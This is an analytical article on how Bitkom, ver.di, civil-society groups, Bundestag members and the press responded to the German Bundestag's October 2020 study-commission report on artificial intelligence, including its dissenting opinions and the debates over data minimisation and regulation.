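# How Industry, Civil Society, Academics and the Press Received the German Bundestag's 2020 Report on Artificial Intelligence

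## The commission and the report it delivered in October 2020

On 28 October 2020, a study commission of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, delivered its final report on artificial intelligence. Members of parliament and outside experts had spent two years on the roughly 800-page report, which covers AI in business, government, health, work, education, transport and the media, and recommends actions for parliament, ministries and other bodies. Trade associations, unions, civil-society groups, politicians, journalists and scholars have since commented on it. Some of them had served on the commission or had colleagues who did, so how its members were chosen and how the report was written affect how much weight their praise or criticism deserves.

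### What the Bundestag asked for

A study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*) investigates one broad subject for a limited time and then advises parliament. In a supplement in simplified German, the Bundestag (2018) described it as a group of experts that examines a topic and gives tips on how to deal with it. The commission cannot legislate, and neither the Bundestag nor the government has to follow its recommendations.

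Already in the founding debate, Petra Sitte of the Left party said it would be a great pity if the commission's results disappeared into drawers without any influence on policy, according to the verbatim record, *Plenarprotokoll 19/42* (2018). In March 2020, while the commission was still at work, Christmann, Gehring and colleagues from the Greens submitted a list of written questions to the government, *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*. They argued that a study commission has an effect only if the government takes up its recommendations. As far as they knew, the government had never taken up the recommendations of an earlier commission on the internet and digital society.

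On 28 June 2018, the Bundestag debated the motion to set up the commission and voted for it. Bartol (2018), in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen*, a press statement for the Social Democrats (SPD), wrote that the Bundestag had set up the commission "today". The executive summary of the final report, which the Bundestag (2020) also published in English, gives the founding date as 26 June, which is probably the date of the motion. A sister motion for a commission on vocational training, *Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission „Berufliche Bildung in der digitalen Arbeitswelt“* (Bundestag, 2018), has the next number in the series of printed papers and is dated 26 June. The governing Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and SPD tabled the AI motion together with the liberal FDP and the Left. The Greens and the right-wing AfD also voted for it, according to *Wenn Maschinen denken*, an article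 in the Bundestag's own weekly newspaper, Das Parlament.

Under the motion, the commission was to give political decision-makers "concrete proposals" and identify where the state needed to act at national, European and international level. Its members were to reach a common understanding of the technology, study its present and future effects on different parts of society, and then develop recommendations together. Some speakers in the chamber questioned the timing. Mario Brandenburg of the FDP supported the motion but would have liked more groundwork, since countries such as Canada, Finland and Japan already had national strategies. Martin Hebner of the AfD asked what a commission reporting in 2020 could still settle when companies were already using the technology.

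### Thirty-eight members, six groups

The commission had 19 members of parliament and 19 expert members, and it first met on 27 September 2018, according to Röspel (2018), in *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein*. The experts had no seats in parliament, but they owed their places on the commission to the parties. The Bundestag's membership list of June 2020, *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), places seven experts under the CDU/CSU parliamentary group, four under the SPD, and two under each of the other four groups.

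Most of the work took place in six project groups, one for each field. Each group had a chair from a different party and wrote its own part of the final report. Schröder and Röspel (2020), two commission members who compiled a digest of the report for trade unionists, count 94 meetings of the full commission and the project groups combined. The full commission had only reached its 18th meeting in February 2020, so the project groups must account for most of the 94.

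| Project group | Chair | Where its recommendations stand |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU) | In one catalogue, after scenarios and an analysis of strengths and weaknesses |
| Government | Anke Domscheit-Berg (Left) | In a general catalogue at the front, with more at the end of the chapters by three working groups |
| Health | Anna Christmann (Greens) | Under each field of action, with ten selected ones in the introduction |
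| Work, education and research | René Röspel (SPD) | With the main challenges in each area, after use cases and a vision for 2030 |
| Mobility | Daniela Kluckert (FDP) | In each thematic chapter |
| Media | Joana Cotar (AfD) | At the end of each section |

The groups worked in two waves. The groups on business, government and health published interim summaries on 18 December 2019, and the other three continued into 2020. The work and education group met from October 2019 to June 2020, which it considered too short, according to its summary, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020). When the pandemic began midway through the second wave, members moved to video conferences, dropped planned focus groups and cancelled a trip to Russia and Finland.

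The parties disagreed from the beginning about how much of this the public should see. The Greens wanted all meetings open, but the CDU/CSU and SPD voted that down. The commission made the experts' presentations public, ran an online platform for citizens from spring 2020 and streamed a presentation of its findings on 28 September 2020. Members could still hold their discussions in private. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2020) for the meeting of 10 February 2020, for instance, lists two hours of public talks on bias, risk classes and the control of algorithms, followed by questions and debate marked as not public. Outsiders could therefore learn little about how members had arrived at a given sentence in the report.

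### One general report and six others

Members gathered the topics from the group discussions that cut across all fields into a general report (*Mantelbericht*). It has chapters on basic terms, data, discrimination, risk, law, ethics, society, ecological sustainability and research, and a late addition on AI and the coronavirus. The six group reports follow it. In February 2020, while three groups were still working, the party spokespersons on the commission were discussing how to write the general report.

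The commission's views on data are therefore spread across several parts of the report. The executive summary draws its proposals on data from the general, business and health reports. The groups also structured their texts differently. The business group wrote scenarios for start-ups, mid-sized firms and corporations, the government group split into three, and each section of the media report took its own approach. Schröder and Röspel, who had helped write the report, said it contained so much information that it was hardly possible to survey, and gave this as a reason for their digest.

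The report's subject is narrower than its length suggests. The commission chose not to define AI and offered a clarification of the term instead. It dealt mainly with learning systems, or software whose behaviour is shaped by training on data, and among these with systems already in use or likely to be within a few years. The general report, in passages that Schröder and Röspel reproduce, states that no AI system comes anywhere near human abilities and that one is very unlikely to in the short or medium term. The commission set aside the subject of far more capable machines, which some critics looked for in the report.

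### Agreement with 71 exceptions

On the day of the handover, Röspel (2020) wrote in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* that the commission's 38 members had debated, analysed and "sometimes also argued". The printed report contains 71 dissenting opinions, about one for every eleven pages, and six replies to them.

A dissenting opinion (*Sondervotum*) lets members endorse the report as a whole while rejecting part of it. The agreed text stays unchanged, with a footnote naming the dissenters and the chapter concerned, and the dissenters set out their view elsewhere in the report. Three of the executive summary's seven chapters of recommendations carry such a footnote. Members of the CDU/CSU group dissented from the chapters on data and on people and society, and three members from the Left dissented from the one on business and work.

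The chapter on people and society, for example, calls a digital tax on the AI-based services of platforms and social media a useful instrument for preserving media diversity. This is a recommendation of a Bundestag commission, but quoting it alone leaves out a dissent signed by eight politicians and four experts from the CDU/CSU, the largest parliamentary group. The dissent covers this chapter and the media project group's recommendations on media markets. The experts did not simply follow the party that had brought them in, as none of the CDU/CSU's three experts in the media project group, Alexander Filipović, Tina Klüwer and Jörg Müller-Lietzkow, signed it.

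Some disagreements appear in the agreed text itself, so they aren't included in the count of dissenting opinions. The executive summary reports that members were divided over whether to sort AI systems into risk classes in advance, as the government's Data Ethics Commission had recommended. A footnote in the business group's interim summary, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019), records that a minority wanted public support only for AI that serves the common good, rather than for AI in general. The 71 dissenting opinions are a fair sign that the consensus had limits, but their number is a poor measure of how deep any one disagreement went, because a dissent may reject a whole policy or only the wording of a single chapter.

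### Which recommendations matter most

The executive summary ends with a "selection" of recommendations, in shortened form, intended to help readers "identify and find central recommendations for action". It groups them by theme: data, research, sustainability, business and work, skills, people and society, regulation and government. The selection has 43 entries, from three on sustainability to nine on business and work. Many entries contain several proposals, and the summary gives no total for the whole report, so 43 is not a count of everything the commission recommended.

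The entries within each theme are not ranked, so a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons has the same standing as a public training platform for AI skills. In one entry, on liability, the commission advises against doing anything for now, since it thought existing law basically adequate and saw no urgent need for new rules. The selection is best read as an annotated index, and it works well enough as one because nearly every entry has a footnote that leads to the full version in the body of the report.

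The summary would be less useful to ministries planning a budget. It says Germany "must invest far more resources in research on AI", but neither that entry nor any other gives a sum. Few entries set time limits. The exceptions include a review of voluntary commitments on data protection after five years and an expert commission on social security that should start work in the Bundestag's next term. Andreas Steier, a CDU member of the commission, said its advice was for the Bundestag, the federal government, the federal states and the European Union, but many entries do not specify which of them should act. For example, the summary calls on "government" to bring AI into schools, although the states run Germany's schools. It also proposes a central control structure for AI with the power to issue instructions, without placing it in any ministry.

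Some groups set their own priorities. The health group chose ten recommendations, the first of which was for a strategy on AI in health with funding settled for the next five years. The business group marked those that a majority of its members found most relevant or urgent. Nobody set priorities across the recommendations as a whole. That would have meant weighing hospital data against start-up funding or the rights of works councils, and members already disagreed about several of these.

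Before the report was finished, Christmann and colleagues put 30 questions to the government, most of them about the first three groups' interim recommendations. They repeatedly asked who in the government was responsible, how much money it had set aside and for what period. Christmann had chaired the commission's health group, and was now asking the government for details that the commission's own recommendations mostly left out. The omission is defensible, because a commission that advises parliament has no budget to hand out, and costing hundreds of pages of proposals would have taken staff and time that a two-year body may not have had. But it meant that a government could welcome the report without committing itself to much.

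### Interest groups with a seat

Several expert members came from organisations with a stake in the outcome. Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom, the main trade association of Germany's digital industry, joined on the CDU/CSU's side. Stefan Heumann, of the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, held one of the two Green places. The Social Democrats' (SPD) parliamentary group sent Lothar Schröder, from the federal board of the large service-sector union ver.di, along with Lena-Sophie Müller of the network D21 and Jan Kuhlen of D64, two associations concerned with digital policy. Schröder left the ver.di board in September 2019 but stayed on the commission as the unions' representative.

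They each worked on particular parts of the text. Schröder was in the groups on business and on work, and Dehmel was in those on health and on work, so the industry association and the union negotiated the chapters on employment in the same group. Heumann was a deputy member of the groups on government and on the media. The Bundestag's official photograph of the handover to its president, Wolfgang Schäuble, *Übergabe von Berichten* (2020), shows two experts, Dehmel and Heumann, with seven members of parliament.

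That same day Bitkom (2020) praised the report as a reference work. Dehmel had helped to write the report, though she had also signed the dissent on data. Her involvement makes Bitkom's praise weaker evidence of how the wider industry received the report than the same words from a firm or association that had no part in it, though it does not make the praise insincere. A member who criticises the report in public may be continuing an argument already lost inside the commission, which readers can check against the dissenting opinions.

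An organisation without a seat on the commission could still have contact with it. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that examines automated decision-making, had no seat, but its head, Matthias Spielkamp, was on the programme for the public talks of 10 February 2020, as was Lina Ehrig of the federation of consumer organisations. Bitkom, which had a member on the commission, also had a speaker there, Rebekka Weiss. The texts that Dehmel, Heumann and Schröder signed as expert members are evidence of their own positions, while the positions of Bitkom, the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung and ver.di have to be taken from statements by those organisations.

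## First reactions from industry, unions and civil society

On the day of the handover, Bitkom's president, Achim Berg, called the final report a "Mammutwerk" (mammoth work) with a unique overview of AI and the policies that could accompany it, and praised it as a reference work of lasting use. He considered it important that parliament had brought politicians and experts together in a commission. He did not mention that one of those experts, Susanne Dehmel, belonged to Bitkom's executive management. The slides of Bitkom's AI survey, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), name them both and are dated 28 September 2020, the day the commission streamed its findings.

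Berg spent most of the statement on what he wanted next, without linking his demands to any chapter or recommendation. He argued that two thirds of Germans saw AI mainly as an opportunity and that the country should now make use of it. He wanted data availability to replace data minimisation, research and funding to focus more on industrial applications, and an "AI education offensive" to give the public a broad understanding of the technology. He also rejected a separate AI law.

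The report already contains what Berg asked for on education and applied research. The commission recommends teaching AI from school onwards, training employees and building a public learning platform. It also wants more advice for mid-sized firms, including AI trainers, and simpler procedures for moving research results into companies. Berg wanted more emphasis on applications, while the commission also wants to expand basic research on algorithms, systems and hardware and give it a permanent place in universities. Neither put figures on this, so it is hard to say how far apart they were.

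### Berg's objection to an AI law

Berg most strongly criticised calls for a separate AI law, which he said went "completely in the wrong direction". He argued that laws should always be technology-neutral and deal with the effects of technologies rather than place a technology itself under general suspicion. For high-risk uses of AI, he wanted lawmakers to build on the rules and authorities that each sector already has.

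The commission's agreed text comes close to Berg's position, although anyone who read only the statement could easily conclude that the commission had called for such a law. In a passage on page 64 of its report, reprinted by Schröder and Röspel, the commission recommends avoiding blanket suspicion of AI systems and keeping regulation proportionate by limiting requirements to high-risk applications. Transparency requirements should depend on how critical a system is in the particular case. According to the Bundestag's executive summary, the commission also wants to start from each sector's existing rules and leave supervision mainly to the authorities that know the sector.

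Berg and the commission agreed on where to regulate, but less clearly on whether a law may single out AI at all. The commission would add AI-specific requirements to a sector's rules where AI creates additional risks. If lawmakers added a special testing duty for learning software to the rules for medical devices, for example, those rules would no longer be technology-neutral in the strict sense of Berg's "always".

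Berg did not say whose demands he meant. He may have meant one of several passages in the report, though none fits well. The media project group recommended replacing some platforms' voluntary measures with legal limits on the behavioural data that political campaigns may use to target voters. It compared this with election advertising by post. Such a rule would govern a practice both online and offline, so Berg's principle does not obviously count against it. The group also wanted to restrict upload filters, which check content before publication, where the decision depends on context, and this restriction singles out a technology only for one use.

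The commission's recommendation on transparency applies to all sectors. It calls for new rules requiring that citizens be told when an AI system is in use, depending on how critical the context is. People affected by an AI-based decision should also get enough information to question it. In a position paper of 2 April 2020, Bitkom (2020) had already called a general duty to label algorithms impractical. But it also suggested a right to a manual check for people who receive an unfavourable automated decision, which is close to what the commission proposed.

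If Berg was objecting to something in the report, it was probably the passages on Europe. The commission calls for uniform regulation throughout Europe and wants Germany to help develop the European Commission's White Paper on AI, a consultation document from February 2020, into a common strategy for "general and sector-specific risks", with certification and approval procedures. The word "general" leaves room for a law that covers all sectors. But Berg did not oppose European rules as such. On 11 September 2020, in another statement for Bitkom (2020), he had welcomed the Bundestag's wish for "differentiated regulation" at European level. It is more likely that he was using the handover to continue an argument with people outside the commission.

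### The harsher verdict on the Data Ethics Commission

Berg's complaint about general suspicion was already a year old. On 23 October 2019, the government's Data Ethics Commission, a separate body, had delivered a 240-page report with 75 recommendations. According to the Science Media Center's summary, *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2019), the report proposed sorting algorithms into five levels by the harm they could do, with a full or partial ban at the highest level.

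That same day, Bitkom (2019) warned of "Regulierungswut", a mania for regulation, and complained that the report put almost all algorithms under general suspicion. Berg said that Germany must not turn itself back into an "analogue island state". He argued that very few algorithms carried a risk of discrimination or physical danger, and that assessing every one was neither necessary nor feasible. In most cases, he said, existing law on contracts, consumers, discrimination, liability and data protection should be enough.

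Bitkom's position paper of April 2020 is calmer and more useful, because it explains in 20 points what Bitkom thought was wrong. Bitkom accepted that rules should vary with risk and agreed with many of the recommendations on data. Its main objection was to horizontal regulation, a single set of rules for software in every field. It wrote that the thresholds were so vague that even a washing machine or a vending machine would no longer count as free of risk. It found the third and fourth risk levels hard to tell apart, and asked who would decide how critical a system was and what would happen when a system or its use changed over time. Rebekka Weiss, Bitkom's contact for the paper, had spoken at the Bundestag commission's public session two months earlier.

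The Bundestag commission did not adopt the five levels, since its members disagreed about sorting systems into risk classes in advance. It also came close to Bitkom on two other points. In its paper, Bitkom had asked for supervision by sectoral authorities and saw no need to change liability law fundamentally. These differences between the two reports are enough to explain why Bitkom treated the second one more kindly, though having a colleague among its authors may also have helped.

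### Data minimisation and Dehmel's dissent

Berg departed furthest from the agreed text on data protection. He wanted "data availability and data sovereignty" to replace data minimisation as the guiding idea. Data minimisation is the principle that organisations should collect only the personal data they need for a purpose, and it is part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. Berg said data were far too valuable for Germany to permanently forgo using them.

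The commission also wanted more data to be available. It recommended trusted intermediaries for sharing data that do not identify anyone, common technical standards, better laws on open government data, and a way for patients to release health data voluntarily and in stages, with the right to withdraw. But it wanted to preserve the GDPR's balance between data protection and innovation. It recommended codes of conduct and certification to help clarify how the law applies to AI systems, and it wanted lawmakers to fix problems found in the GDPR's official evaluation without changing its fundamental principles. Berg's demand is incompatible with this recommendation because data minimisation is one of those principles.

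Dehmel had not accepted this part of the report either. She and 13 others signed a dissenting opinion on the executive summary's chapter on data and on the general report's recommendations on law, which include the sentences about the GDPR. The signatories were eight CDU/CSU members of parliament and six of the seven experts whom that group had brought in, all but Tina Klüwer. This dissent had wider support among the experts than the one on the digital tax, which four of the seven signed, including Dehmel.

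The footnote on the dissent gives no reasons, and the recommendations it covers go beyond data minimisation. They include a proposal to examine whether deliberately re-identifying people in anonymised data should become a crime. Dehmel's signature is therefore good evidence that she rejected part of the agreed position on data law, but it does not show that she or the other signatories wanted to give up data minimisation. Berg did make that demand, speaking for the association. He did not tell readers that the passage on the GDPR was disputed, which was relevant to his argument and would have made his praise for the report look less complete.

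Bitkom also used "data availability" more narrowly than the phrase suggests. In October 2019 Berg rejected any general duty for companies to make their own data available, saying that foreign competitors would laugh if German firms handed it to them. In April 2020 Bitkom accepted rights of access to company data only in limited, specialised laws, such as those on electricity metering and payment services. The Bundestag commission saw a need for action here and named two routes, promoting voluntary sharing and developing policies on data access rights. Bitkom's reasons for caution included trade secrets and freedom of contract, but its position would loosen the limits on how companies use personal data while leaving them largely free to decide who sees their own data.

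Berg did not mention the digital tax either. In its April paper, Bitkom counts nearly all "global players" among its members, so some of them might have had to pay the tax.

### From "tomorrow" to a reference work

Bitkom had been more impatient halfway through the commission's work. On 20 December 2019, as the Bundestag debated the first interim results, Bitkom (2019) demanded that politicians start implementing them "tomorrow" rather than wait for the commission to write down every good idea. Berg said that advisers were important, but that accelerators were at least as important.

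Berg also wanted a national care register, more uniform data protection rules in health, faster approval of new technologies, and at least temporary reimbursement of their costs during a test phase. He credited the first two proposals, which are also in the final report's executive summary, to "the experts". Dehmel was a member of the health project group, so Bitkom was partly endorsing proposals that one of its own executives had helped to develop.

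In the same statement Berg argued that Germany could not support every area of AI, because almost every computer application would soon involve some AI. He proposed concentrating on medicine, where Germany already led in computed tomography scanners, and on AI control systems for autonomous vehicles and aircraft, as successors to the gearboxes and drivetrains that Germany exported. In September 2020 he again called for faster action on decisions made long before, and criticised German technology policy for spreading its money too thinly.

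The final report clearly fell short of these demands because the commission had set no priorities among its recommendations. Berg did not raise this in October. He mentioned mid-sized firms and public administration as places where AI could prove useful, but no longer named a proposal that the government should carry out first. Praising the report as a reference work committed nobody, including Bitkom, to a timetable. Bitkom could have used the handover to say which recommendations it would press for.

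### A scorecard for the unions

The most detailed early comparison between the report and an organisation's demands came from the union side. Lothar Schröder and René Röspel had made a digest of the report because it was almost impossible to get an overview of the full text. INPUT Consulting, a non-profit consultancy in Stuttgart with long-standing ties to Schröder, edited and published the digest in November 2020. In a table at the front, Schröder used traffic-light colours to rate how far the commission had taken up 21 demands ver.di had made on AI. He rated 15 as met, four as partly met and two as unmet.

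| ver.di demand | Schröder's rating | Nearest recommendation in the executive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Fair distribution of work | Partly met | New business models should help secure and expand employment |
| Stronger social insurance, with contributions from platform operators | Partly met | An expert commission should examine coverage for vulnerable platform workers |
| A legal right to lifelong training | Partly met | Training must be accessible to everyone |
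| A special data protection law for employees | Partly met | Limits on collecting staff data for automated systems |
| State-supported part-time training | Unmet | None |
| Encouragement and protection for whistleblowers | Unmet | None |

Schröder was an expert member who had helped negotiate the chapters on employment, so he was grading his own work. He presented the ratings as his personal conviction and had left ver.di's board more than a year before, so they are not the union's verdict. To his credit, he did not give full marks, and the demands he marked down include some of the most expensive for the state and employers.

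Some of the ratings look generous. The commission recommended working towards a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which fits ver.di's demand for a ban. But Schröder also marked as met the demand that AI must create more jobs than it destroys. An advisory commission cannot ensure that, so the green light can mean at most that the commission shared the aim. In its executive summary, the commission expects AI to eliminate some jobs and create others, and calls for better projections and for new business models that help secure and expand employment.

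Schröder considered two other demands met, a binding check for dangers before any AI system goes into use and the binding exclusion of hazards from the outset. Both are hard to reconcile with the passage on page 64, which limits requirements to high-risk applications and which the digest reprints a few pages later. ver.di also demanded that anyone using a chatbot always disclose this, whereas in the executive summary the duty to inform citizens depends on the context. Schröder may have had more specific passages from the chapters on work or the media in mind, but readers cannot tell because the table gives no page numbers for its ratings.

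In his statement for the SPD on the day of the handover, Röspel described more modest gains, listing four recommendations his party had achieved. Two called for more research, on the labour market and on how people and machines work together in companies. A third called for a public and political discussion of the future of social security. The fourth would change the law most directly, by expanding co-determination, which gives works councils a say in company decisions. The executive summary words this more cautiously, saying that co-determination "needs to be updated" and that the earlier balance between employee rights and property rights should evolve.

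Schröder and Röspel were open about the digest's political purpose. They chose passages for their relevance to working life and existing union positions, and partly according to Schröder's "personal preferences". They wanted to give unions text to quote when lobbying lawmakers. That is a reason to read the scorecard with care, because a recommendation is more useful in lobbying if the commission appears to stand fully behind it. The excerpts are more dependable than the ratings because Schröder and Röspel copied them unchanged from the report and gave the page for each.

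### AlgorithmWatch and the civil-society record

There is no known statement by AlgorithmWatch on the final report. On 28 October 2020, the day of the handover, AlgorithmWatch launched a large study of its own, the *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The launch was an online event with members of the European Parliament and guests from the European Commission, universities and business.

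AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2021) cannot be a reaction to the commission's final report, because the imprint of the German edition gives its editorial deadline as 30 September 2020, four weeks before the Bundestag published the commission's report. AlgorithmWatch also examines automated decision-making whether or not the software learns from data, while the commission dealt mainly with learning systems. In the chapter on Germany, Well (2020) observed that public debate tends to label automated decisions as AI and to blur the lines between digitisation, automation and machine learning. Her first example was the federal police's trial of face recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station, which civil-society groups had criticised for poor results and possible violations of fundamental rights.

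AlgorithmWatch did have links to members of the commission. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig, one of the commission's experts, had worked with it and a group of state media authorities on a study of Google searches before the 2017 federal election (Wiley Industry News, *Computer scientist at the University of Kaiserslautern in the Enquete Commission*, 2018). They found that Google personalised its results much less than expected, with only one or two links differing on average when people searched for the same politician. That project did not make Zweig a spokeswoman for AlgorithmWatch on the commission, just as being nominated by the FDP did not make Aljoscha Burchardt, another expert member, a spokesman for that party. He told an interviewer for FIfF, an association of computer scientists concerned with peace and social responsibility, that he belonged to no party and answered only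 to himself.

On 25 January 2021, AlgorithmWatch presented the German edition of its study *Automating Society 2020* online. The speakers included Anna Christmann, who had chaired the commission's health project group. According to the announcement, the discussion would focus on how public administrations want to handle automated decision-making and whether it needs specific legal rules.

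## The parliamentary debate and the press in November 2020

On 5 November 2020, eight days after the handover, the Bundestag debated the final report for an hour. There was no vote. Wolfgang Schäuble, who presided, explained that the parliamentary groups had already voted inside the commission and that nobody had tabled a motion, so the chamber only took note of the report. Most of the 15 speakers in the Bundestag's transcript had worked on the report themselves, so their praise is unsurprising. Their complaints are more informative, because they knew the text and had often already lost the argument over it.

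### Kolbe's plea to read it

Daniela Kolbe of the SPD, who had chaired the commission, opened the debate by insisting that the report was practical and that some of its recommendations were "very concrete and very specific". She said it offered health politicians proposals for obtaining more health data and for using AI in a pandemic, and labour politicians proposals on research and co-determination. She called the report compulsory reading for economic policy and joked that it had "only" 800 pages. She ended by asking members to read it and work together to implement it quickly.

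Kolbe's deputy, Stefan Sauer of the CDU/CSU, said that members had written only 500 of the report's pages themselves and that there were more than 90 dissenting opinions. Mario Brandenburg of the FDP counted over 230 proposals, far more than the 43 entries selected for the executive summary. Brandenburg liked the report's content better than its form. He said that after two years of discussing high tech, the commission had produced 800 pages of "low-tech, namely paper", designed for parliament's own use, and that it should have tried harder to reach the public. Kolbe's speech tends to support this criticism, since she had to promote the report even to the parliament that had commissioned it.

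### What the parties still wanted

Peter Felser said that the AfD had approved the report and added several opinions of its own, but he called the text the lowest common denominator of all the groups. He was mainly concerned about dependence on American and Chinese technology, and argued that Europe would get little out of AI if it remained a "digital colony" without competitive hardware, software and networks of its own. His colleague Marc Jongen complained that the other parties had rejected a central AI campus, a "German MIT". Daniela Kluckert of the FDP, who had chaired the mobility group, replied that the AfD had not written a line or taken part in any discussion there. Her criticism concerned only one of the six groups, and Joana Cotar of the AfD had chaired the one on the media.

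Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU wanted to move from data minimisation to "data care" (*Datensorgfalt*), with data pools and trustees, and said that her group had argued for this in its dissenting opinion. Elvan Korkmaz-Emre of the SPD said she had read some of the dissents with astonishment because they would strike out data minimisation and purpose limitation, the rule that organisations may use personal data only for the purpose for which they collected it. Judging by these two speeches, the dissent on data that Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom signed was very probably aimed at data minimisation itself, a detail missing from the footnote in the executive summary. Bitkom's president was therefore asking for something that the largest parliamentary group also wanted.

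Schön also cited a survey in which two in three people wanted to use the opportunities of AI, up from about half when the commission began. She thought parliament's work on the subject had played an important part in the increase, though she didn't give the commission sole credit. That influence is hard to believe, because the commission had kept most of its work from the public for a year and a half.

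Brandenburg wanted more optimism and more technology-neutral rules. He objected most to ex ante regulation, which sets requirements before a product is in use. He said Germany was not leading in AI and was behaving like the last runner in a race who demands a speed limit for the others. Kluckert suggested that every ministry pick ten AI applications, put them out to tender and introduce them. This was an FDP proposal, not the commission's, but it was more specific than most entries in the executive summary because it included a number and identified who must act.

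René Röspel of the SPD was more concerned about the workers AI would displace than about how many jobs it would create overall. If robots replaced ten forklift drivers and 20 jobs appeared elsewhere, he said, his party would still ask what happened to the ten. He wanted retraining, stronger co-determination and graded risk management. In his statement on the day of the handover, he had also described the commission as an attempt to make the discussion more factual, because AI frightened many people.

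Anna Christmann said that the Greens had pushed for the chapters on climate protection and the coronavirus. She found the report more European in spirit than the government's AI strategy, and pointed to a Green dissent calling for clear rules on how social media use AI to choose what people see. Danyal Bayaz, also of the Greens, was more worried about the state's data. He said that insolvency figures were over six months old and the latest tax data sometimes dated from 2014, so ministers were making economic decisions partly without current data. He quoted the business newspaper Handelsblatt, which had called Germany a developing country in statistics in reference to its economic data, not the commission's work.

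Judith Gerlach, Bavaria's digital minister, had responded on the day of the handover. In her ministry's statement, *Gerlach zu Enquete-Kommission „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (Bayerisches Digitalministerium, 2020), she called the report a good basis for further debate. She wanted rules above all for high-risk applications and warned against slowing down small firms and start-ups. The commission had recommended much the same on page 64 of the report, but Gerlach mentioned no particular recommendation, so it is largely unclear which ones Bavaria would have supported.

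### Why the Left abstained

Every parliamentary group in the commission approved the report except the Left, which abstained. Petra Sitte explained why in a press release, which Hoffmann (2020) quoted in *Nicht besonders clever*, an article for the left-wing weekly Jungle World. She criticised the lack of proposals for basing AI on a different, European idea of social and democratic values. Instead, she wrote, the commission had defined Germany's development only in competition with the USA and China. She rejected this as pure *Standortlogik*, which judges policy by how well it serves the country as a place to do business.

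Sitte added in the chamber that the Left had repeatedly had to press for the common good, and that the conflicts had been sharpest in the groups on work and business. She wanted Europe to regulate the few companies that dominate the platform market. She also found the recommendation on autonomous weapons too vague. It used the word *Ächtung* (outlawing), which is common in international negotiations, while the Left wanted the government to call for an immediate ban. The union representative Lothar Schröder, however, had marked ver.di's demand for a ban as met by the same wording.

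Sitte overstated the case in the press release. Jongen read out a sentence from the report in which the commission asks that AI prioritize people's well-being and dignity and benefit society. The commission also wanted uniform European rules. But Sitte's objection is stronger on public funding. Only a minority in the business group had wanted to limit support to AI that serves the common good, and a ministry can't decide which funding applications to reject just from the principle that AI should serve human dignity.

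The other parties criticised the Left's abstention. Kluckert accused the Left of refusing to honour democratic custom although the commission had accepted many of its demands. Marc Biadacz of the CDU/CSU would have preferred a yes or a no. Sauer said the commission had "lost" both the AfD and the Left, and held the two largely responsible for the 90 pages of dissents. Judging by what Felser and Kluckert said, he was wrong about the AfD's vote, and his own group had also written dissents on data and on the digital tax.

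Hansjörg Durz, also of the CDU/CSU, made the better argument. He did not object to the Left's dissenting opinions but could not understand why it then refused to approve the whole report, since dissenting opinions exist to make such approval possible. But Sitte was objecting to an assumption behind the whole report, and a dissent on one chapter is poorly suited to that. The Left's abstention also did not block anything. Jessica Tatti of the Left called out that her party was not obliged to agree with the others on everything.

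Sitte also complained that the majority had kept the public out for at least a year and a half, and said this must never happen again in a study commission. Christmann agreed that online participation had come far too late, and Brandenburg also wanted more of it.

### A page in the Bundestag's newspaper

Das Parlament, which the Bundestag publishes, devoted a page of its 9 November issue to the report and reprinted speeches from the debate in a supplement. Sandra Schmid's news report on that page summarises the first six speeches and offers no judgement. It does not mention that the Left abstained, or that other parties spent part of the hour-long debate attacking the Left for it.

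The other article, *Die neue Zaubertechnik* ("The new magic technology"), is by Friedhelm Greis, an editor at the computer magazine Golem.de. Greis mostly explained how neural networks learn and where they fail, but he was also mildly favourable about the commission. He thought the commission was right to set up six project groups, because AI raises such different problems in different fields. He expected that the work had improved members' understanding, which he thought necessary. In the founding debate, Durz had said that Google's translation program improved by translating billions of words a day, but according to Greis, such a program learns from translations made by people.

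Greis found that the report gave a good overview of a complex subject. He called the demand to put people at the centre no magic formula. Legislators would still have to decide, for example, whether to allow self-driving cars that make some mistakes. He also wrote that members had unanimously regretted the commission's closed meetings. In the transcript, however, only speakers from the Left, the Greens and the FDP criticised how late or how little the public had been involved. The CDU/CSU and SPD had voted against opening all the meetings.

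### Hoffmann's charge of vagueness

The harshest judgement came from Hoffmann in Jungle World at the end of November. Most of her article is about AI in newsrooms, and it discusses the commission mainly through its media group. Hoffmann argued that none of the project groups had developed concrete measures. She gave two examples that can be checked: a digital tax that nobody had worked out and an inspection body for algorithms that members could not agree on. Neither her article, in a left-wing weekly, nor Greis's, in a parliamentary newspaper, can represent the German press as a whole.

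She was right about the tax. The media group wrote in its summary of 7 September 2020, published by the Bundestag, that adapting competition law and, "where appropriate", introducing a digital tax seemed sensible for preserving media diversity. The summary contains nothing else on the tax. The commission was slightly more specific in the executive summary of the whole report, where it named the AI-based services of platforms and social media as the thing to tax. A finance ministry would also need to know the rate, which companies would pay and what would happen to the revenue.

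Compromise is a weak explanation for the vague wording, because twelve members from the CDU/CSU's side dissented from it anyway. The majority was going to outvote part of the largest group regardless, so it could have said more about the tax it wanted.

The inspection body is a better example of compromise. The SPD had called for an "Algorithmen-TÜV", named after the associations that inspect cars and technical equipment in Germany. According to Hoffmann, it was meant to stop software from discriminating against people, for instance when they apply for credit or a job. The commission wants certification and approval procedures at European level, which are tools such a body would use. In the same passage, which Schröder and Röspel reprinted, it also wants companies and authorities to develop standards for managing risk. But the passage does not provide for an inspection body, and leaving supervision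 to each sector's authorities works less well for software used across many sectors, such as programs that rate job applicants.

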